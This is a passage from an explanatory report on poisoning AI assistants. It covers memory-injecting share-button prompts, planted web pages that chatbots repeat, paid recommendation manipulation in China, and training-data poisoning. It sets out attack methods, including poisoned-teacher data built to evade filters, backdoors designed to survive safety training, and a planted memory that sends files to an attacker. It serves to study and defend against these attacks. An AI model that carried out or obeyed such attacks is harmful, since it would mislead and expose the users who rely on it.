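Microsoft found that all of the 31 were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and traced the practice to publicly available marketing tools. The best-known method is CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) proposed it in June 2025 as an answer to falling traffic from Google. The article supplied sample links for five assistants, a free link generator and a WordPress plugin. It also suggested that online shops spread such links before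 Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already know the brand when they looked for bargains.

LLMrefs turned the method into a free code package, which Microsoft names in its report. The package's description, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *citemet* page, includes a template prompt with a blank for the brand name. Other firms sell the idea more bluntly. Seatext's *Conversational Search Optimization*, for example, advertises "AI Memory Injection".

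The marketers have little evidence that the technique works. Yesilyurt published charts of traffic from AI assistants without a comparison group, warned that few visitors might click, and admitted that the links had problems with free ChatGPT accounts. The marketing software firm Insites calls the effect on memory "our theory" in *How digital marketing agencies can optimise for AI search* and says it is still testing the idea. Search Engine Land found no evidence that the buttons lead AI systems to cite a site more often at scale.

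The article reports that visitors to one popular food blog, Leite's Culinaria, used its AI buttons 5,416 times to find substitute ingredients and 745 times to summarise a recipe. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 one winter to 1,835 the next, but the blog had also added written summaries to some pages, and more people were using ChatGPT anyway.

### What Microsoft counted

The 50 are different wordings, so one prompt counts once whether a company sent it to ten people or a million. Microsoft's report leaves out most of the figures that a measure of incidence would need:

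| Question | Microsoft's answer |
|---|---|
| How many different prompts? | 50 |
| How many companies wrote them? | 31 |
| How many AI-related links did the researchers review? | Not reported |
| How many people received or clicked one? | Not reported |
| How many assistants saved the instruction? | Not reported |
| How many recommendations changed? | Not reported |

The 31 companies planted the instructions, though a headline such as "31 companies in AI poisoning" could suggest they were the victims. The victims would be the people who clicked, and nobody knows how many there were or where they worked.

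Microsoft concluded that the scale and variety of the cases suggest the technique is "already widespread". The variety is well supported, since recipe sites and law firms are unlikely to have copied each other directly. The scale is not well supported, because it depends on how many companies the reviewed links came from. If they came from 3,000 companies, 31 would be about 1%, and if they came from 300,000, it would be about 0.01%. Microsoft also describes a growing trend, but its data cover a single 60-day period, with no earlier count for comparison.

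However, 31 is almost certainly too low a count of everyone using the technique. The researchers looked only at links in e-mail, so they would have missed buttons on web pages that nobody had e-mailed. Search Engine Land says hundreds of bloggers have tried AI buttons, though many of these may only summarise an article or convert a recipe's quantities.

Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, so some of the 50 prompts may have had no effect by the time the report came out.

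Microsoft has published search queries that could supply some of the missing information. Its business customers can run them on their own e-mail and Teams messages, and one query finds staff who clicked a suspicious link. The pump maker could use them to count its own cases. The queries look for words such as "remember", "trusted" and "future", so they would also return a harmless link asking about the future of seal materials, and someone would have to read the results.

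### Later sightings

Reflectiz's article, which CyberExperts' *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) had discussed by 7 August, describes two more companies without naming them. One sells software for obtaining website visitors' consent, and its blog buttons sent assistants a prompt to tag the site as a source of expertise. The other sells web security. Every page comparing it with a competitor invited readers to get a second opinion from AI, and the Grok button sent a prompt to base the summary only on the company's own page and save the company as a trusted source.

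These sightings show that the practice continued after Microsoft's warning, or at least that nobody had removed the buttons, but not how common it is. Reflectiz, which sells a service that detects such links, and CyberExperts both repeat Microsoft's 60-day count, which is still the only one available. Either company in the sightings may also have been among Microsoft's original 31, since neither report gives names.

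### How often an instruction sticks

The nearest measurements come from a laboratory study of poisoned documents, not links. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other texts, and gave these texts to six models with memory. They measured how often the model saved the planted note, how often a separate program that chooses relevant memories fetched it in a new conversation, and how often a fetched note changed the model's behaviour.

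The crude version of the attack put the instruction in a fake user review at the end of the document. For the optimised version, one language model drafted a template, a second criticised its failures, and the first revised it. The results below cover notes about a user's preferences and beliefs, in systems where the model itself decides what to save. The last two columns cover later conversations on a related subject.

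| Model | Crude instruction saved | Optimised instruction saved | Saved note fetched later | Fetched note changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

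Multiplying the rates for the three steps gives a rough chance that a crude instruction affects a later conversation on the same subject, about 1% for GPT-5.4 (0.030 × 0.94 × 0.42) and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.624 × 0.90 × 0.83). When the later conversation was about something else, the program fetched the planted note only 3% to 8% of the time. That would matter little to a seal manufacturer, which only needs the note when the buyer asks about seals.

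It is unclear which column applies to Microsoft's prompts, because they were as simple as the crude instruction but arrived as the user's own request, which a model has more reason to obey. If a hypothetical 10,000 people had clicked on such links, the rates for the crude instruction would imply between 0 and 7,900 saved notes, depending on the assistant.

Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, where 24 out of 25 worked on each. This shows that the laboratory results carry over to real products, but it isn't a success rate for attacks in general, because the researchers tested only attacks that had worked before.

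The design of the memory system made a large difference. When a separate program decided what to save, the crude instruction got through at most 5.4% of the time. Design also affects how saved notes get back to the agent. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared an agent that loads its saved notes into every new session with one that searches them only when it decides to, and found that agents that save and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. A search may also bring in a planted note that it didn't pick. In an example in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a search returned 12 harmless facts, one of which was linked to the poisoned record, and the system then added that record to the agent's input.

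A product update can also accidentally weaken old instructions. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people complain that ChatGPT now seems to keep a general summary of their preferences instead of the exact instructions they saved. If so, ChatGPT may not retain a request to remember one seal manufacturer in a usable form, though a few complaints are weak evidence.

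Some models detect the manipulation. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent's memory files contained a planted rule to always recommend an Amex credit card. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged the rule as suspicious, ignored it and offered to delete it. But it left the decision to the user, so the rule stayed in the files for later sessions.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a defence that tells the model not to form memories from outside documents. With automatically refined wording, it cut the optimised attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.2% across the six models, although an attack adapted to the defence still succeeded 64.6% of the time on Kimi K2.6. The defence would probably not stop a pre-filled link, because the link looks like a user's request to remember something, which the defence deliberately allows.

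### Poisoning, injection or marketing

Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compares it with adware, software that fills a user's screen with advertisements. It involves both prompt injection and memory poisoning, which have separate entries in MITRE's classification. It is not data poisoning under NIST's strict definition, and even under the broadest use of that term, a prompt that the assistant ignores is only an attempt.

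Reflectiz calls a prompt poisoning, rather than marketing, when it permanently changes an assistant's memory without the user's knowledge or consent. It therefore treats a payment company's pre-filled, flattering question about itself as aggressive marketing, but the consent company's buttons as poisoning. Search Engine Land agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive, but argues that a prompt the user can read and choose to send is closer to a bookmark and affects only that user's assistant. Its example of good practice is a recipe site's prompt that asks the assistant to summarise a page and associate the site with expertise in air-fryer cod "for future reference". Several prompts on Microsoft's list are almost the same apart from the subject.

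The button's label is probably a better test for memory poisoning than the wording of the prompt. Someone who clicks "Remember this site" has asked the assistant to remember it, but someone who clicks "Summarize with AI" has asked only for a summary, and the company added the saved endorsement for its own benefit. By that test, the attempts Microsoft describes count as memory poisoning, though most look low-stakes. Three weeks of slightly biased recipe advice is a nuisance, but the same bias in a purchasing department could change who wins a contract.

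Including these cases can greatly increase an incident count. MITRE's registry has two incidents of poisoned training data. Adding Microsoft's 31 companies would make 33, and adding the 50 prompts instead would make 52. Both totals would mix attacked systems with the companies or texts behind attempts that may have had no effect. The OECD's incident monitor counts the whole finding as one incident, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*. The entry's AI-generated summary mistakenly refers to more than 50 companies. Its AI-generated explanation classifies the harm as realised because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts, but Microsoft's report doesn't identify anyone who followed a biased recommendation. The report's example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

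### Whether criminals use it

Criminals appear to make little use of memory poisoning so far, though this is one specialist's judgement rather than a measurement. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that attackers are not yet using it broadly and that most examples come from security researchers. This is compatible with Microsoft's finding if "attackers" means criminals and not companies' marketing departments.

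Researchers have described planted memories that are more dangerous than an endorsement. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covers work by the security company Forcepoint on hidden web text that an agent stores as a fact and trusts weeks later in an unrelated task. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which would send the attacker a copy of each file. Notes meant to change an agent's actions were harder to plant than notes about preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5% of the optimised notes of this kind, while GPT-5.5 saved 91.5%.

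A marketing link could also help a criminal indirectly. Microsoft points out that many of the sites that use these links to gain an assistant's trust have comment sections, and an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers write there. Kasabji recommends recording the source and date of each memory, letting unverified ones expire, and having a person approve payments and contracts. At the pump maker, such a record would show that the note praising the seal manufacturer was saved the afternoon the buyer asked for a summary of the manufacturer's blog.

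## Web pages written to change what chatbots say

In February 2026, a reporter published one false article on a personal website, and within 24 hours Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it. This is retrieval poisoning on the open web, which doesn't require anyone to click a planted link, as the memory prompts do, or get a file into a company's document store. A network of pro-Russian sites and a paid trade in China exploit the same weakness on a much larger scale. Tests of all three show planted pages turning up in chatbots' answers, but provide much less evidence of how often this happens to people asking ordinary questions. No company has publicly documented a loss from it.

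### The hot-dog champion

Thomas Germain, who covers technology for the BBC, had heard from a search specialist that companies were manipulating chatbots with blog posts. To test this, he spent 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results all repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

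The subject made this easy. Almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so no other page competed with Germain's. Researchers call this a data void, a subject on which good sources have written little or nothing.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article with herself in first place, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that more pages mentioned his claim by then, including his own BBC story explaining that it was false.

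The evidence suggests that the trick worked through live search, although *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a security expert's blog post (Schneier, 2026), presented it as an attack on training. Developers take weeks or months to train a large model on text they collected earlier, so an article written one day can't be in the weights the next. The answers also changed when the page changed. Some answers had mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously. One page was enough, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a behaviour in training. The page might still enter a later training set, but it would be one document among billions.

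### A network that publishes millions of articles

The Pravda network is a group of websites that automatically translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, counts more than 150 sites in over 80 languages. Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea, runs them. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder in 2025, but the sites are still online.

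In February 2026, a Belgian entertainment radio station's website reported that President Zelenskyy had told Belgium's prime minister on a call that the front line was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never took place. Twenty Pravda sites republished the story, in languages from Greek to Portuguese.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, puts the network's output at 6.3 million articles in 2025. Most have few readers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* reports that the group's researchers had earlier found the sites so awkward for people to use that they suspected the real audience was software. They called the tactic "LLM grooming".

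That motive is inferred, but there is more direct evidence for a separate Russian operation run by the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned firm. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained. They include monthly quotas for influencing AI systems and a plan for more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. The quotas show intent but not whether the pages changed any answers, and contractors have good reason to exaggerate their influence to the officials who pay them.

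### Why one test found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated a Moscow-based network's false claims 33% of the time, as Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to UNITED24 Media's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*, the researchers put 15 false claims to each chatbot in three styles, which produced 450 answers in total.

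*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a similar test that academic researchers ran on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. Only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. The chatbots could not have improved that much in seven weeks, so most of the difference from NewsGuard's results must come from how the two teams tested them.

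The academics asked 13 questions: five from NewsGuard, three about well-known falsehoods the press had already debunked, and five about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. The well-known falsehoods produced no Pravda citations, NewsGuard's questions produced 14, and the obscure details produced 20. The network gets cited on subjects nobody else has written about, much as Germain's page was.

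NewsGuard uses three styles of prompt. One asks neutrally about a claim, one assumes the claim is true, and one asks for help spreading it. The third tests whether a chatbot will assist a propagandist, which is a fair test but has little to do with an employee looking something up.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* accuses NewsGuard of counting some answers against the chatbots even though they mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions or its scoring rules, so outsiders couldn't check the scoring.

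Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, while Copilot and Grok did so in as few as 3.8%. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and the academic study tested only four, so a few weak performers among the other six could have raised NewsGuard's average.

The 5% figure has its own weaknesses. The team asked only 13 questions, all in English, and collected the answers on a single day. Both teams started from known falsehoods, so neither figure is the chance that an ordinary answer contains Russian disinformation. Suppose 2% of an employee's questions fall into a data void that somebody has filled with false pages, and the chatbot repeats the falsehood 30% of the time. Then 0.6% of all answers would be poisoned. The 2% is invented because nobody has measured it, and the result rises or falls in proportion to it.

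### What the newest tests found

NewsGuard's audits had ranked Claude as the most reliable chatbot since it began searching the web in March 2025. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reports that in late April 2026, Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users (15%) and cited Russian state-affiliated sites each time. It had cited such sites in 4% of answers in the seven earlier audits. Three answers is a small number, though, and if the true rate were still 4%, about one in 23 audits of this size would find three or more.

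Marc Faddoul, who runs the auditing group AI Forensics, gave NewsGuard a possible explanation. News coverage of the Pravda network often links to its sites to expose them, and search engines treat links as a sign of importance. If he is right, journalists may have helped the network the way the BBC article helped Germain's page.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that mainstream outlets had not covered. Both models repeated the contested claims in about 70% of answers, but that figure includes answers that named the source and warned that the claim was unconfirmed. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers on these claims. For Claude, the figures were 28% and about 20%.

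The answers also varied widely between attempts. The researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers said there was no evidence of it, some reported the claim with a warning, some reported it without one, and some stated it as fact.

The largest test found the least cause for alarm about the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), published in November by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from four AI assistants. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual,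 though they rarely identified sources as state-owned.

The rate did not rise as the election approached, and Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election showed a similar pattern, at 20.9%. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues therefore attribute the differences mainly to how assistants find sources in each language, not to a coordinated campaign. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that chatbots cited the network in only two of 30 queries by reporters at the German broadcaster NDR, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

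Two other studies looked at Russian sources outside the Pravda network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) questioned four chatbots in five languages in 2025. The British think tank Demos collected 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one sanctioned outlet, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026).

| Test | Questions | What was counted | Share of answers |
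|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False claims from Pravda | Claim repeated | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure false claims | Claim supported | 5% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Neutral and slanted questions | Russian state-attributed source cited | Almost 20% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | New pro-Kremlin claims, Claude only | Claim repeated to a typical user | 15% |
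| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | Claim supported or amplified | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims in data voids | Claim presented as true | 20% and 34% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | A national election | Hostile-state source cited | 4% to 35%, by language |

The rate at which chatbots cite a source should not be averaged with the rate at which they repeat falsehoods, since a chatbot can cite a Russian news agency for an accurate date. Demos also found that 52% of answers directly rebutted the false claim, so chatbots usually did not support the propaganda even when the question was built around it.

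These tests used researchers' questions, and there is less evidence about real users. Web-traffic figures in 24 Kanal's *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою* show that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to sanctioned or pro-Kremlin sites in the last quarter of 2025. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey results, population figures, Google search trends and an assumed number of answers per visit, so an input that was ten times too high would make the total ten times too high.

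### Buying a recommendation in China

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that chatbots will find and use it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, but on 15 March 2026 the annual consumer-rights programme of China's state broadcaster, CCTV, showed some that was not. Chen (2026) describes the broadcaster's test in *315晚会曝光AI“投毒”灰产链，暴露大模型背后算法高危漏洞*, an article in the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald.

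An industry insider bought a program called Liqing GEO on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9. The program wrote more than ten articles about it, with made-up customer reviews, and posted two of them online. Two hours later, when asked about the Apollo-9, a chatbot described the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and suggested the device for older people.

That was another data void, because nobody else had written about a wristband that didn't exist. For the harder second part of the test, the insider published 11 more articles over three days, including eight fake expert reviews and two industry rankings, then asked chatbots for a good health wristband without naming one. Two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists, ahead of real products. Chen doesn't say how many chatbots the insider tried, so this isn't a success rate, but it shows that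 planted pages can affect chatbots' recommendations even on a subject with plenty of genuine pages.

According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI植入广告︱百元可上生成式引擎推荐榜 虚假机构排名越名牌* (2026), reporters from the Shanghai news site The Paper paid a GEO firm 100 yuan, about $15, to promote a cosmetic clinic they had made up. Half a day later, one chatbot ranked it first among reliable clinics in a district of Wuxi and credited it with 22 years in business. The reporters also posed as a bankrupt maker of heart supplements, and in under four hours the firm got it ranked above well-known brands such as Swisse.

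Regular customers pay about 1,000 yuan a month, or tens of thousands a year. They can also pay to hide criticism. A leading provider that described its work as fully compliant told Chen's newspaper that it could bury complaints, such as those about slow service, under large amounts of favourable content.

The size of the trade is unclear. A provider in Jiangsu said it signed 20 to 30 brands a day, but it was talking to a potential customer. Chen cites an estimate that GEO services in China were worth more than 4.2 billion yuan in 2024, while Analysys' *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026) puts the market at 250 million yuan in 2025. These estimates differ by a factor of about 17, so they can't be measuring the same thing, and neither separates honest optimisation from fabrication.

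Officials responded quickly. The Ministry of State Security warned that hostile groups abroad were using GEO to spread rumours, according to Datayuan's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*. Fines followed, although they were small:

- **Beijing, June 2026.** The market regulator in Chaoyang district fined Baifu Technology 50,000 yuan. Yang (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, reports that the GEO firm had invented a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate for itself and spread the figures online to improve its own ranking in AI answers. It had also bought its own award plaques, six of them for 2,400 yuan.
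- **Shenzhen, October 2026.** The city's regulator fined another small provider the same amount for publishing invented industry scores so that chatbots would cite them, according to ITHome's *给 AI 植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家 GEO 服务商被市场监管局处以 5 万元罚款*.

A provider that charged 1,000 yuan per customer and really signed 20 to 30 brands a day would earn back a 50,000-yuan fine in about two days.

In their commentary *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, the competition-law specialists Chen and Zhu (2026) explain why such cases reveal little about harm. To punish false advertising, a regulator has to show that the content was false or misleading, but not that a chatbot cited it or that a customer believed it. Proving that a firm had disrupted an AI service by technical means would take much more evidence, such as repeated tests over time and records of what the firm posted and when.

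### Suppliers, medicines and laws

A company whose staff use a public chatbot for research is exposed to these pages even if it has connected none of its own documents to the chatbot. Supplier research is probably the most exposed. Chen cites a figure from the research firm IDC that more than 60% of business users in China turn first to AI platforms for information about suppliers. If a buyer at the pump maker asks a chatbot for the best steel seals for a particular pump, the question is narrow, few independent pages cover it, and every seal manufacturer has a reason to publish a page of its own. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, about 44% of the time, cited a list by a company that ranked itself first. Such a list may contain nothing false, but it is an advertisement, and the chatbot's answer may not make that clear.

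The known examples involving medicines are also commercial. Germain found Google's AI repeating a cannabis brand's false claim that its gummies were "free from side effects", and reviews of a medical product that drew on a company's fake study. An employer choosing health products for its staff could come across the same pages.

A planted page is unlikely to change a chatbot's answer about an established statute, because many official and professional sources cover it. The risk is higher for a rule published last week, which has far fewer sources. Chen and Zhu are more worried about questions about which lawyer to hire, because a law firm that invents its rankings, case numbers or satisfaction scores could cost clients money and delay their cases.

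No public case links a business loss to a planted page. Baifu's customers come closest, since the firm served 27 companies and some may have chosen it because of the invented figures. The regulator did not identify any that had, and Baifu says no customer was harmed. People's Daily Online's *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* reports that a Hangzhou court awarded 100,000 yuan to a social media platform in a case against sellers of a tool for mass-producing fake product recommendations. But the platform's loss came from damage to its own content, and nobody had to show that a chatbot had repeated the posts.

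Checking costs little compared with the purchases at stake. Anyone who looked up the invented clinic in the official licence register would not have found it. Similarly, the pump maker can treat a chatbot's list as names to investigate and get certificates from the body that issued them rather than from a page the chatbot found.

### How well the countermeasures work

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Soon after the BBC story, Gizmodo found that Google's AI Overview no longer named any hot-dog champion and that ChatGPT, when pressed, called the claim misleading. The fix did not cover similar pages. Germain had also made up a ranking of traffic police who use hula hoops, and when Scientific American's podcast host searched for it during their interview, the AI Overview praised "Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland", who does not exist.

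The Apollo-9 has a similar history. Chatbots now correctly identify it as a fake, but the blog aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which replaced the planted articles as the main source on the subject. The day after the broadcast, a video creator successfully repeated the trick with a different invented product. News coverage corrects only the answers about the product it exposes, and most planted pages will never be covered on national television.

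The Global Disinformation Index tested blocking known propaganda sites on Claude, using a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block list and for only one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the false claims hardly differed (10 and 13 of 34), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. One likely reason is that sites not on the list carried the same claims. A block list also requires knowing the targets in advance, which is possible for a sanctioned network but not for a seal manufacturer's new blog.

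Some Chinese specialists want chatbots to give more weight to licensed and authoritative sources. This would block the cheapest way to influence chatbots' answers, since reports that Chen obtained from two large GEO firms show that chatbots mostly cite platforms where almost anyone can post, such as Douyin and Bilibili. It would also make genuine small suppliers harder to find.

Clear labels would help readers even where filtering fails. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, while Mistral did so for 20%. A buyer can act on a warning that every source for a claim belongs to the company that benefits from it.

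## Why a poisoning could go undetected or unreported

No public record shows a company losing money because someone poisoned the data its generative AI learned from or retrieved. Either such attacks are rare, or most victims don't notice or don't report them. Experiments show that some poisoned models pass the tests and filters a company would normally use, and the law rarely requires a company that finds poisoning to tell anyone. Poisoning could be more common than the record suggests, but it is probably not an everyday problem.

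### A medical model that passed its tests

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Eric Oermann and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false claims about vaccines, according to a passage of the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The false text came from 2,000 AI-written articles that cost $5 to generate. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that its scores on standard medical tests did not change.

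Oermann's team simulated a poisoning attack using the Pile, a public training set. An account from his hospital group, NYU Langone, explains this but also says the team injected misinformation into popular models such as GPT-4, which can't be literally true because outsiders have no access to GPT-4's training.

General tests miss damage confined to one subject because they ask few questions on any one subject. If a medical exam has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and the poison makes the model miss two more of those five, the score falls by 0.2 percentage points, well within the normal variation between models.

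Even a tester who suspected vaccines would need a lot of answers. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 20% of probing questions, an invented figure, and the poison raises that by 4.8%, to about 21%. A standard approximation for the number of answers needed from each model is

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average rate and *d* is the difference between the two. Here it comes to about 28,000 answers per model. If the 4.8% means percentage points instead, 1,200 would be enough. Either way, the tester needs a clean version of the same model for comparison, and a customer doesn't have one.

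The website that carries the poison may look normal to visitors too. Oermann's team showed that invisible HTML code could hide fake articles on a page, including a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. A crawler could still collect the hidden text.

The researchers had more success checking the model's answers than testing the model. Software compared the medical claims in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the conditions it treats. The software caught 91.9% of the harmful content. It runs on ordinary computers and works with any model.

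About one in five of the software's alarms was false, based on figures from Artsi and colleagues, and the proportion would be much higher in everyday use. Assuming that a quarter of the test passages were harmful, the software wrongly flagged roughly 8% of the harmless ones. At that rate, in a hospital where one answer in 1,000 is harmful, only about one alarm in 80 would be right.

Medicine also has an unusually large body of settled facts to check against. No knowledge graph covers the pump maker's suppliers, but the company could compare every recommendation with a table of approved seals. That would catch a forged approval but not a subtle preference for one approved supplier over another.

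### Poison that survives cleaning

A company that fine-tunes its own model can inspect the training examples first, which usually helps. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that inspection doesn't stop. The attack is based on subliminal learning, a 2025 discovery that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated text. In the original experiments, a model trained on strings of numbers written by a model with a preference for owls picked up the same preference, but the trait generally didn't transfer when the two models came from different families.

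Draganov and colleagues made the effect work across families in four steps:

1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly.
2. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling".
3. They had another model, which knew about the attack, rate each remaining answer three times, and they deleted any in which it detected the slightest favour towards the target.
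4. They fine-tuned other models on what was left, which included answers such as "59°" to a request to convert 15°C to Fahrenheit.

The fine-tuned models then named the target when asked for their favourite country, leader or religion, while models trained on clean data almost never did. The researchers applied further defences to the poisoned data before training. The results below are for GPT-4.1, which answered 50 such questions per target.

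| Target | 10% of examples deleted at random | Filtered again by a model told about the attack | Every answer reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With 50 questions, a ten-point difference could easily be chance, but the attack clearly survived in most cases. None of the filters in the main experiment found more than 6% of the poisoned examples, although the same kinds of filter found every one in a conventional backdoor dataset. The few suspicious answers they found included a list of party supplies that mentioned "bin liners", a British expression.

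The researchers say the attack survived 11 defences, though one of them was the random deletion in the first column, which is a control. The strongest of the other ten was a classifier trained on examples of the poison, which no real defender would have. It stopped the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini but not the other three.

The exact way the preference is transmitted is unknown. Models may learn similar associations between wording styles and subjects in pretraining, in which case a slight shift in phrasing would be enough to transmit the preference. Open-ended requests, such as to write a story, transmitted it much better than requests with one right answer.

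A major practical limitation of the attack is that its success depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training set, not the number. By default, every example came from the poisoned teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attacks that Souly and colleagues tested needed a roughly fixed number. Someone who slips 90 examples into the pump maker's 4,000 purchase requests therefore probably couldn't use the poisoned-teacher attack. A contractor hired to write all 4,000 could, and might do it by accident if their own AI tool had a bias.

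The experiments also used only short answers, and nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. Auditing the finished model worked better than filtering the data. When researchers asked the poisoned models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a second model flagged a problem in every case, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the evaluations of clean models. The method performed much worse on a backdoored version that favoured Catholicism only when the user mentioned Reagan. An auditor would have to think of asking about religion and Reagan together to find that preference.

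### Backdoors that outlast later training

A backdoor that tests miss is a bigger problem if routine later training doesn't remove it. The best-known evidence that it doesn't is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained models to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the backdoor stayed active after safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that in one configuration the models inserted flaws slightly more often after the safety training. The increase could be chance or a sign that the models had become better programmers.

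Hubinger's team planted its backdoors directly, not through the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues planted theirs through pretraining, using 250 documents, but noted that they had not tested whether such backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Hu and colleagues tested this in 2026, and the backdoor with the company name in a file path survived almost intact.

The trigger rarely worked right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor emerged during the first round of clean fine-tuning. A developer who tested only the pretrained model for backdoors, because all the later data was clean, would have missed it. Ordinary ability tests would not have revealed it either, since the largest poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent.

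Attackers can also design a backdoor to last through further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency* describes P-Trojan, a 2026 method that picks the trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning ordinary tasks change the model in similar directions. Further training on ordinary tasks then weakens the backdoor less.

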